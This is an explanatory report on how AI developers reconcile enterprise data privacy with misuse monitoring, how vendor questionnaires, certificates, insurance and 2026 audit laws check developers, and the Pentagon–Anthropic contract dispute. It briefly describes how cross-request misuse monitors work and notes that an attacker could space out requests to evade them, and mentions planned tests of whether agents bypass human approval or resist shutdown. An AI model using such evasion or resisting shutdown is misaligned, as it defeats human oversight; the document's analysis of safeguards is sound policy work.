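Anthropic said in a September 1 post, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that most of the businesses it worked with understood the security argument. Many, especially in regulated industries, still found the models difficult to use. A bank that lets a new supplier hold its data has to notify its own customers, update its contracts and satisfy internal rules on storing and auditing sensitive material.

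The other difficulty was who might read the text. Law firms hold privileged material, banks hold information that could move share prices, and drug companies hold reports on side effects. Rules often limit who may see this material, and the companies have trained and cleared their own staff to handle it. Under the June rule, nobody at Anthropic could read stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could open one that the automated systems had flagged, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. The procedure was careful, but to a law firm the reviewer is still an outsider. Standard security certificates would not have helped, because they cover how well a supplier protects data, and these customers needed Anthropic not to have it.

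The 30-day period also had exceptions. The education company DeepLearning.AI pointed out in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years, and that a court can demand any data that exists. In the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court had ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said this did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data.

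Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI. So did the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark and did not want to expose its private test questions. Nobody outside Anthropic can measure the lost sales. Anthropic withdrew the model on June 12 and restored it on July 1 (Lutkus, 2026, *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*). Customers who refused the retention rule could stay with older Claude models, which still offered zero data retention, so Anthropic may have lost upgrades more often than whole accounts.

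### How the redesign works

Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1 and opened a public beta on November 23, four days after its shares began trading. For a customer that turns on every option, it works as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and Claude's answers go into the customer's own cloud storage and stay there for 30 days. The customer pays its cloud provider for the space, and Anthropic charges nothing.
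2. The customer holds the encryption keys, decides who may open the files and keeps the record of who did.
3. Automated software scans the stored text for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that go beyond what their users intended. Jon Turow, who leads this work at Anthropic, told Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that the cloud service would run the software in occasional 15-minute scans.
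4. When the software finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains neither prompts nor answers, for the customer's security team. Anthropic gets an alert too, but cannot open the text behind it.
5. The customer's own staff look at the text and decide what to do.

Customers can keep the June arrangement because storage, keys and fully automated review are each optional. The beta did not yet cover Claude on Microsoft's cloud.

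Anthropic says it developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important to the world's financial system. The largest banks worked partly through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and Bank of America. Its president, Scott DePasquale, said eight members had helped define who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, as saying the design "gives us exactly what we asked for". It also cautions that these were large buyers who chose to take part, so their views are poor evidence about the wider market.

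Help Net Security noted that Anthropic had argued for storing data "for a meaningful period of time" without explaining why this should be 30 days, and had not disclosed how long a stretch of traffic the software examines at once. An attacker who knew that length could space out requests to avoid detection. DeepLearning.AI wrote before the beta opened that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published its criteria for unsafe activity, an independent audit, or an explanation of how software reads text that the company says it cannot see. Software has to decrypt text before scanning it, so the customer still depends on whoever writes and updates that software. The summary of *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team working on this kind of privacy technology, lists software updates among the open challenges.

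### What OpenAI and Google offered

In its August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the 30-day rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quoted the passage on August 19, the day OpenAI declined to follow. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention to eligible customers and previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing. It said that some recent deployments had required customers to let their supplier keep sensitive content, and that this conflicted with many organisations' obligations.

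OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the danger. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. The two companies also arrived at similar designs:

| | Anthropic's June rule | EFS, all options on | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud account | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys |
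| Who may read flagged text | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, who may choose to share it |
| What the developer receives | The text itself, if flagged | An alert without the text | The type and severity of the activity |

OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against a customer, who can appeal by sharing the relevant text. Its one exception to zero retention is for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report. By late November only a small group of companies had Private Safety Processing, and there was no date for a wider launch, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI had also begun testing Private Inference, which is meant to hide the text from OpenAI even while the model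 processes it.

Google's data retention terms depend more on product features than on how dangerous a model is. According to Business Standard, Google may log prompts in certain circumstances to monitor abuse. When a customer connects Gemini to Google Search, Google may store some derived queries for up to three days. When a customer connects it to Google Maps, Google may store prompts and answers for 30 days, for engineering reasons. Customers have to configure their settings carefully to get zero retention.

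OpenAI's announcement probably added to the pressure on Anthropic, but it can't have started EFS. Bloomberg reported a day later that Anthropic was already building such a system, and the banks had by then spent months on the design. Anthropic treated data retention as a commercial issue as well as a technical one. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's launch post for the next model, lists retention alongside price among the customer feedback the company had addressed.

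### Whether the protection survived

Most of the automated review remains under EFS. Software can still compare a month of requests and look for the same kinds of attack. Anthropic already wanted to rely less on human investigators, and its roadmap includes a goal of building a system by January 1, 2027 that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement, though the first efforts will cover only some products. Anthropic therefore gave up its reviewers' access to these customers' text before it had met that goal.

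How much that matters depends on who the attacker is. If a thief uses a bank's stolen key, the bank wants to stop the thief, and its staff know whether an odd series of requests came from a colleague running an authorised test. An Anthropic reviewer would have to guess. EFS is probably better than the June rule in this case. If the customer itself is the attacker, or the culprit works on its security team, the detailed alert goes to the suspect. Anthropic gets its own alert, but would have to decide whether to cut off a paying customer without seeing any of the text. The risk is small with a regulated bank, but larger if Anthropic extends the arrangement to customers it knows less well.

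An attack that uses accounts at several companies is also harder to spot when each company's text is stored separately. Anthropic could notice several alerts arriving together, but only if the activity at each company was suspicious enough to trigger one. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions monitoring across accounts but does not say whether this includes accounts at different companies.

The clearest loss was the temporary suspension, for some customers, of a safeguard that Anthropic had called essential in August. From September 1 until EFS was ready, a period of at least twelve weeks, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this exemption to customers' own internal applications and lets Anthropic withdraw it. The filters that check each request as it arrives stayed on. The RSP's promise to maintain protections against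 chemical and biological weapons rests mainly on such filters, so the exemption probably did not breach it.

The comparison with May 2026 is more favourable. Customers with zero data retention then had only the filters that check one request at a time. Six months later, both Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to offer them monitoring across requests as well. If Anthropic had insisted on the June rule, some regulated firms would probably have moved their most sensitive work to OpenAI, whose wider monitoring was still in testing. The June rule did prevent firms that stayed on older Claude models from misusing Fable, but it did so by denying them access to it.

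The buyers in this dispute did far more than check that a document existed. But the questions DePasquale listed are about custody and confidentiality, where the banks answer to their own regulators. None is about the share of attacks the software catches, and Anthropic gave no such figure in its announcement. EFS makes it easier for customers to find out, because the alerts now arrive in their own systems. With Anthropic's permission, a bank could stage an attack with a dummy key and see whether a Safety Case appears. No customer can check Anthropic's tests for biological weapons in this way. None of the customers Anthropic quoted in September mentioned having staged such an attack.

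## Questionnaires, certificates and audits in corporate purchasing

The banks that got Anthropic to change its retention rule employ security chiefs who can argue with a developer about encryption keys. Most companies have no such staff, so their purchasing departments send the supplier a questionnaire, ask for its certificates and file the replies. Amelia Williams of the consultancy Trilateral Research wrote in Observer that most purchasing teams lack the expertise to audit an AI system before they buy it, and that a few dominant developers can set terms without negotiating. Trilateral sells help with this problem, but the questionnaires suggest she is right.

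### A questionnaire for banks

FS-ISAC, an association through which financial firms share information about cyberthreats, offers its members a ready-made form. People from Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Mastercard and other firms contributed to FS-ISAC's *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024), which explains how to use the accompanying spreadsheet:

1. The bank scores its planned use of the product from 1 to 3 on five points: the use case, how far the product reaches into the business, whether it will handle confidential data, what happens if it fails, and the potential for exposure.
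2. The highest score sets the length of the questionnaire. A bank that scores 1 on four points and 3 on the last sends the longest version.
3. The supplier fills it in, choosing from set answers.
4. The spreadsheet copies everything into a final report, which the bank can save as a PDF to record that it did its checks.

The shortest version of the questionnaire covers basics such as privacy notices, information security and which underlying model the product uses. The middle one adds legal compliance, the handling of software flaws, and how the supplier validates and moderates its model. The longest adds data retention, change management and logs. None of the seven categories of question is about catastrophic risk. A bank can edit the form to add a question about the developer's safety framework, but it would have to come up with that question on its own.

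The scoring is also based on the bank's planned use of the model and does not reflect what the model can do for other people. A bank that wants a model only for staff training may score 1 throughout and send the shortest form, even if the developer has just rated the model Critical for cyberattacks. That is sensible for the bank, whose own risk is small. The answers produce no overall rating, so two banks can receive identical replies and reach opposite decisions.

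FS-ISAC wrote the guide in early 2024, when few developers had a safety framework to ask about, but some recent advice also omits frameworks. *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing* (Sweeney, 2026), published in December 2026, months after the Hugging Face break-in, advises buyers to seek proof that the product pays for itself. Its five steps to take before signing cover the supplier's leadership and continuity plans, the customer's ability to leave, price caps, in-house control of permissions and audit trails, and agreed measures of success.

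### The Cloud Security Alliance's 320 questions

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, has a newer and much longer questionnaire, whose current version, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), came out in June 2026. It has 320 questions based on a list of 247 control objectives in 18 subject areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

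CSA also tells auditors what to look for when the supplier is a company that trains models, in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). Some of the items would suit any office, such as background checks on new staff and a rule against leaving confidential papers on an unattended desk. Others are specific to AI, such as tracing where training data came from and hiring testers to trick the model. A safety framework would belong with the fifteen items on governance and risk, and these come closest to it:

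- **Risk management programme.** The developer needs a documented programme, approved by its leadership, for finding, assigning and accepting risks. The examples of risks are bias, drift, overfitting, data leakage, manipulation by attackers and corrupted training data.
- **Impact assessment.** The developer must regularly evaluate the ethical, societal, operational, legal and security effects of its system.
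- **Policy exceptions.** The auditor looks at recent departures from policy, including "ad hoc model releases", and checks that someone approved each one.

None of the fifteen mentions a safety framework, a trigger level for a dangerous ability or a promise to hold a model back. Anthropic could truthfully answer yes to the question about a risk programme because of its RSP, but so could a developer that tracks only bias and data leaks, so the answer does not help a buyer tell them apart. The item on exceptions is more promising, because an auditor who applied it to a developer's safety framework would have to find out whether the developer had released a model without finishing the tests it had promised, and who had allowed that.

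Whether a yes without evidence is enough depends on how the buyer uses the form. A typical question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", and the form has a section where suppliers can justify their answers and give evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) publishes completed forms in an online registry called STAR. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Critical AI SaaS on Google Cloud* (2026) describes the AI questionnaire as "a set of Yes/No questions". According to CSA, a supplier reaches Level 1 of the registry by completing and submitting the form, and can choose to have an automated system score its answers. Level 2 requires a passing score from that system and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard.

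Nobody outside the supplier has to check a Level 1 answer, and at Level 2 the certificate serves as the outside check. The guidelines also refer the auditor to certificates. To confirm that a developer undergoes independent assessment, the auditor should obtain its ISO or SOC 2 reports, if it has them.

Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) reports that CSA's STAR registry holds more than 3,400 assessments and that purchasing teams use it to compare suppliers. It appeals because a supplier answers once and every buyer can read the answers. Microsoft and the customer-service company Zendesk reached Level 2 within weeks of the launch of the AI version in October 2025. Comparing the leading model developers is harder. CSA's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but no answers to the AI questionnaire. CSA's *Listings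 for OpenAI* (2024) shows the older cloud security questionnaire and nothing specific to AI. A buyer could not use these two entries to compare how well the companies guard against bioweapons, or even how they manage AI risks in general.

CSA has acknowledged the gap. In April 2026 it announced an extension of its controls, described in *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), that will add new controls "where critical gaps exist". Assessors would test, for example, whether an AI agent can get around a step that needs human approval, and whether a shutdown mechanism works under pressure. These tests could produce much better evidence than a "yes" on a questionnaire. Most of them concern agents escaping control, but they also cover resistance to jailbreaks.

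CSA plans pilot audits in 2027 and aims to finish that December, more than four years after the first safety framework. Its project page, *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, names the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving as founding benefactor. Corporate buyers may well use the result, but the work needed a charitable grant to start.

### What the certificates cover

To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company defines which of its activities are in scope, writes an AI policy, assesses risks by its own criteria, chooses controls and reviews whether they work. It hires an accredited certifier, which checks documents, interviews staff and samples records, then returns each year for a smaller audit. If the company's procedure calls for a risk assessment before every release, the auditor might pick three releases and check that each has a signed assessment. The company can keep its certificate even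 if one of those assessments wrongly states that a model cannot help to make a pathogen.

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria for security and, if the company wants them included, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For a Type II report, the auditor might check that departing staff lost access to the company's systems by the deadline. Type II is the strongest of the documents buyers ordinarily receive because it includes the auditor's tests and any failures found, but suppliers usually share it only under a confidentiality agreement.

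AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched in July 2025 and pairs certification with insurance. It requires regular technical tests of the agent and a review of documents. Its section on harm to society requires guardrails against cyberattacks and against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SecurityBrief UK reported in July 2026 that CSA had begun to recognise AIUC-1 certificates in its registry. CSA's chief executive, Jim Reavis, said that companies need a clear way to identify providers with third-party validation.

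| | What the auditor examines | Catastrophic risk | Companies with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company runs the AI management system it describes | Only if the company includes it among its own risks | Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft |
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether security controls worked over a period | No, though good security makes model weights harder to steal | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Cloud |
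| AIUC-1 | The agent's safeguards, including technical tests | Yes, guardrails against misuse of the agent | Sellers of agents, such as the voice-software company ElevenLabs |

AIUC-1 is therefore the only one of the three that always covers catastrophic misuse. But the company that sells an agent has usually bought the model from another company. The seller's auditor can test whether the finished product refuses a request about nerve gas, but is in a poor position to judge whether the model's developer tested the model properly before release, stopped when its framework required it to, or protected the weights from thieves, who could use a copied model without the agent.

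### Insurance as a check on sellers

AIUC-1's link to insurance could give insurers a financial reason to care whether the certificate is right, because they pay the claims. An auditor collects its fee from the company it audits and rarely pays when that company later fails. Buyers have some reason to want the cover, since Observer reports that suppliers of AI agents increasingly use contracts to exclude liability for important AI-related harms.

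An insurer might cover the seller of an AI agent for losses of up to $10m (all the figures in this example are invented). If the agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a loss of at least that amount, the policy costs the insurer $200,000 a year on average. If better safeguards cut the chance to 0.5%, the cost falls to $50,000. The insurer would therefore spend up to $150,000 a year on testing that secured the improvement, or offer a careful seller a lower premium. This works for leaked records and bad refunds, where claims are frequent enough for insurers to learn from experience.

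Suppose the same seller also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $200bn. The expected damage to the world is $20m a year, but the insurer's expected cost is $1,000 a year, because its loss is capped at $10m. The insurer has no commercial reason to spend more than $1,000 a year on preventing the disaster. It also has no past claims from which to estimate whether the odds are 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100.

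The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300m for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and $300m is less than one per cent of that. The next month the newspaper reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. An insurer that doesn't cover AI has no reason to inspect the companies that make or sell it. Insurance probably makes sellers of AI agents take ordinary failures more seriously, but it probably does little about the severe risks that safety frameworks address, unless a government makes developers carry far more cover.

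### What happened with ISO 14001

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to know whether certified companies manage AI better. Its environmental counterpart, ISO 14001, dates from 1996 and works in much the same way. A factory writes an environmental policy, sets its own targets, checks its progress, and hires a certifier to audit the system. The standard contains no limits on pollution, so a factory that pollutes heavily can be certified.

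Two 2005 studies by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found benefits from certification. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* compared about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. *Covenants with Weak Swords* looked at more than 3,000 facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution and found that those with the certificate cut their emissions more than those without. Cleaner factories may be more likely to seek a certificate, so Potoski and Prakash controlled for each facility's past emissions and compliance and modelled the decision to join. Such adjustments are never perfect, but the result is encouraging because the researchers chose ISO 14001 as an example of a weak programme, whose members undergo outside audits but need not publish the results.

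For *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), Olivier Boiral carried out case studies of nine certified organisations in Canada. He found that many had adopted the system largely as a formality. They produced the documents and passed the audits, but the system had little connection with daily work. Scholars call it decoupling when a policy exists on paper but practice stays the same. Nine cases are too few to show how common decoupling is, but they do show that an outside audit does not rule it out.

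In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann compared how thoroughly certified facilities had implemented the standard with how well they performed environmentally. Facilities that had implemented it well performed better than those that had implemented it badly. Both held the same certificate, so a customer could not have told them apart by the certificate alone.

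These findings are compatible. Suppose a third of certified factories cut their emissions by 12% because of the standard, and the rest change nothing. The average cut is 4%, which a study of thousands of factories may detect, while a researcher who visits nine will mostly find factories that have the certificate but made no cuts. The certificate is somewhat informative on average but unreliable for any particular supplier.

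Outside pressure seems to explain much of the difference between real and ceremonial adoption. The factories in Potoski and Prakash's studies faced government inspectors and had to report their emissions, so neglect could show up in the figures. Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed Chinese companies certified under ISO 9000, a quality-management standard, for *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (2006). Companies followed the standard more faithfully if their customers cared about it, monitored them and seemed likely to punish lapses. Roughly the same two things, the chance of exposure and the loss that follows, deterred hollow policies in the earlier worked example, and both are missing when a customer files the certificate and never asks again.

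How auditors are paid also affects how accurately they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports an experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire their own pollution auditors. Under the normal system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements found that 59% did. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, they assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the pay also depended on accuracy. Auditors in this group became 80% less likely to report a dirty plant as clean, and the plants reduced their pollution.

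An AI auditor's work would probably be harder to check than an emissions audit, where a second inspector can measure the same chimney again. The closest equivalents for AI, such as the share of forbidden requests that get past a filter, depend heavily on the skill of whoever runs the test.

### The audit laws of 2026

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315) also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, as California and New York do. The framework must cover topics including catastrophic risks, safeguards, cybersecurity, governance, outside evaluations and the developer's internal use of its models (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

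According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois requires each large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act and the internal controls behind it. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Act has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and that neither California nor New York requires an audit.

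This audit goes well beyond an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the developer cannot leave catastrophic risk out of scope. It is still an audit of compliance, so the auditor should catch a developer that skips a test it promised, but a developer that promises only two easy tests and runs both may well pass. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also has gaps. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out that it excludes risk from information already available to the public in similar form. Developers and auditors may interpret this exclusion very differently when a model explains published biology better than the publications do.

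The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, says in its summary of the Act that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. That rules out auditors who own shares in the developer, but it doesn't remove the interest that the Gujarat experiment exposed, since auditors still want the client to hire them again next year.

Customers will see some of the audit report, because the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. It must also send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. This is more open than buyers used to SOC 2 reports would expect. The value of the public version will depend on how much the developer blacks out, and the first ones will not appear until 2028. Until then, buyers in Illinois and elsewhere can read the developer's framework and the report it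 must publish with each new model. That report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part.

The fines are too small to deter a large developer by themselves. The maximum is $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one, according to Carahsoft. At its May 2026 run rate, Anthropic takes in $3m in about 34 minutes. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so a customer who reads a damning audit can stop buying from the developer but cannot sue under the Act.

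A federal rule could also replace the Illinois audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state agency must designate equivalent or stricter federal requirements, including those on independent audits, and that a developer can satisfy the corresponding state duty by meeting them.

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies agreed to internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to independent audits, and to a board-level committee that reviews internal reports on the controls. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", but the government announced no way of enforcing it. Duball mentions no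 duty to show the audits to customers. An accord like this makes it easier for a purchasing department to record that a vendor is independently audited without learning what the auditor examined.

The version of California's Assembly Bill 1405 that legislators debated in 2025 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors. This would help buyers check whether an auditor is genuine and has a bad record. Developers would still choose their own auditors from the register, and since California's safety law does not require audits of the largest developers, the register would do little for their customers by itself.

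Instead of waiting for the published summaries, large customers could ask for the full report under a confidentiality agreement, as they already do with SOC 2. They could also write into the contract that the developer must tell them about any serious finding. If a developer agreed to let the auditor in, customers could copy the Gujarat arrangement by paying into a common fund and choosing the auditor themselves. The big banks could organise this through the Analysis and Resilience Center, which they used to work on Anthropic's data rules.

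## The contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, examines its suppliers far more closely than a purchasing department can with a questionnaire. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing the company to work on secret projects, and it tests each new Claude model itself before anyone may use it in operations. In February 2026 the department declared Anthropic a risk to national security after the company refused to drop two limits on what the military could do with Claude.

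Both limits came from Anthropic's usage policy. The RSP, which Anthropic rewrote in the same week, has no trigger level for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to change it. The dispute is still relevant here because the Pentagon understood Anthropic's restrictions and treated them as a defect.

### The agreement and its two limits

Most of the reliable detail comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200m, to build AI into the department's work.

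Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human making the decision.

Anthropic could not enforce either limit and had to rely on the Pentagon to comply. It cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and it cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov includes software that scores how risky each prompt is, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the software cannot block anything.

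### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon said that Anthropic would first have to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses, which Judge Lin found consistently respectful. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which left the Pentagon less room to compromise.

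Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree, and made two seemingly contradictory threats if it refused. He would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits.

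Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 the next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work that had nothing to do with defence.

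Michael afterwards wrote a four-page memo of justification, dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Claude.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The two companies' limits seem to have worked differently. Anthropic's were contract terms that ruled out two uses even where the law allowed them. OpenAI's deal reportedly had a "safety layer", a phrase from an internal memo by Amodei that leaked to the press in early March. Amodei called the layer "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about the deal. He was writing to his own staff about a rival that had just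 taken his customer, so his description is hardly neutral.

Hegseth's January instruction also covered OpenAI's contract. If the Pentagon followed it, OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused, and any limit beyond the law had to be built into the software.

A limit in software can be at least as strong as one in a contract. Suppose an analyst asks a model to sort the location records of a million Americans. The request might break Anthropic's contract, but Claude Gov had nothing that could reliably stop it, and Anthropic would never have found out. A filter could block the request immediately. But if the Pentagon had insisted on a filter that let every lawful request through, the filter would have added no protection beyond the law. How much protection OpenAI obtained depends on what its software layer blocks and who can change the settings.

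The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic by employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities. Their employers had no commercial reason to join them. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon could get AI elsewhere, and events proved him right within a few hours.

### Who should decide

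The government's argument rests on democratic authority. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts decide what those forces may lawfully do. On this view, a supplier that forbids a lawful use adds a veto that nobody voted for. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, made a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), writing that commanders face uncertainty when "a mission-critical AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

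Michael gave two examples of that uncertainty. He said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation when speaking to a software vendor. The first example is more worrying, because officers would not want to wait for a supplier's answer during an attack. The second looks weak, because Amodei had confirmed before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop it.

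Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that a mistake could be terrible. Amodei also thought that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans", in ways that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. Throughout the talks he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

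Coming from a supplier, the argument about weapons is stronger than the one about surveillance. Manufacturers often say what their products are not safe for, they know things about them that the buyer does not, and the objection would disappear if a later model proved reliable. The argument about surveillance is political and much closer to Hegseth's complaint, because Anthropic was in effect saying that Congress had not done enough. But businesses often turn down lawful work for moral reasons, and a democracy does not normally require them to explain why.

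Neither side disputed that the Pentagon and Anthropic could stop doing business with each other. Thayer wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quoted her remark in March that, if the concern was the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude". The lawsuits were about whether the Pentagon could also punish Anthropic for refusing.

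### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The case before Judge Lin in California concerned Section 3252 of the military code, which Congress passed after senators worried about attacks on defence computer systems. The case concerning Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

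Judge Lin blocked the president's order and Hegseth's measures on March 26 while the case continued, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in Section 3252, and that the law did not let Hegseth order contractors to stop all dealings with a supplier.

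Her strongest evidence was the government's own conduct. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years while it gave Anthropic high security clearances. It recorded no concern about Anthropic as a supply-chain risk until the talks had become public. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. In court the government also dropped its original claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation, and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version before delivering it.

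The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict. On September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that he had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

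| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest words for the conduct | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes, according to Judge Lin | No, according to the D.C. Circuit |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | A harmless error |
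| Result | Permanent injunction against the Pentagon | Designation upheld |

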